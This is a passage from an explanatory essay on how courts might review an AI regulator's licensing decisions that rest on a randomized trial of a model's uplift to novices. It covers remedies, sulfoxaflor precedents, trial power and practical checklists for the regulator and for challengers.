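Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for announcing a new causal effect, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues want more lenient tests for dangerous abilities, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It is harder to declare a model harmful under the first approach than under the second. A judge would have no good legal reason to impose either approach on a regulator that had explained its choice.

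### Remedy: what each challenger would get

If the safety group wins its challenge to the one-sentence grant, the judge must decide under *Allied-Signal* whether to cancel the licence while the regulator reconsiders. The Ninth Circuit cancelled sulfoxaflor's approval because leaving it in place risked more environmental harm than removing it. The group would similarly argue that leaving the model's licence in place risks more harm than cancelling it. The developer would reply that the regulator could easily write a better decision from the same file, which counts against cancelling.

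Winning may not get the group a larger trial. In 2016 the EPA approved sulfoxaflor again, for limited uses, without the studies the court had ordered. It gave full approval in 2019, then lost again in the Ninth Circuit in *Center for Food Safety v. Regan* (2022), this time for breaching the Endangered Species Act. The group should ask for a deadline and a specific list of questions the regulator must answer.

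Even if a court sets aside the one-sentence refusal, the developer must wait for a new decision, so it should start a second trial the day it sues. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in eight weeks, much less time than either Anthropic case took to reach a ruling on the merits. A trial with 370 people would take more space and money, but the developer would need the results whether it won or lost.

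If the larger trial produced the same success rates, 20% and 33%, the interval would run from about 4 to 22 points. That would show that the model helps novices, but not whether it helps them by more than the limit, so the regulator would still have to judge how much assurance is reasonable.

If the reasoned decisions survive review, the safety group can still object when the licence comes up for renewal after six months, and the developer can reapply when it has either of the things the regulator asked for. The regulator named both in writing, so under *Wages* it would have to explain itself if it then demanded something else.

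### A checklist for the regulator's file

- Write into the rule whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the interval. The 15-point rule didn't say, which gave both challengers an argument.
- Calculate the size of the trial before recruiting anyone. Thirty people per group had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise at the limit.
- Record the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and any sign that the internet-only group secretly used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about unsanctioned AI use and about models that change during a study. In this case, both reasoned decisions depended on knowing that the safeguards were off.
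- Keep the evidence that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. Without it, the 13 points may say little about weapons.
- Publish every document before comments open, including late ones such as the safeguards report.
- State the estimate, the interval and the mistake the regulator most wants to avoid. The one-sentence decisions left out all of them.
- Answer each milder option that someone has proposed, such as the release to vetted laboratories.
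- Compare the result with earlier licences, and explain any difference in treatment.
- Make the finding in the statute's own words, and make sure it would hold if the second trial never took place.

### A checklist for the challenger

- Establish standing first, which will be harder for the safety group than for the developer.
- Put the arithmetic into the comments, so that the regulator has to answer it. The safety group should submit the interval and the one-in-four figure. The developer should submit the estimate of 13 points and its evidence on safeguards.
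- Propose a specific alternative before the decision. The developer's offer of a vetted release gave it a *State Farm* argument that it couldn't have created afterwards.
- Search the record for places where the regulator's staff disagreed with its conclusion. The EPA's own request for more bee studies did much of the damage in the sulfoxaflor case.
- Check whether the regulator followed its own number, and whether it has treated a similar result differently before.
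- Identify any step the statute required and the regulator skipped, and explain what would have gone into the missing comment.
- Argue that the reasons don't support the decision, rather than that the model is safe or dangerous. A judge can accept the first argument without choosing between 13 points and 35.
- Ask for an order that matches the harm. The safety group needs a stay before anyone publishes the weights. The developer needs a deadline for a new decision, and a second trial already under way.
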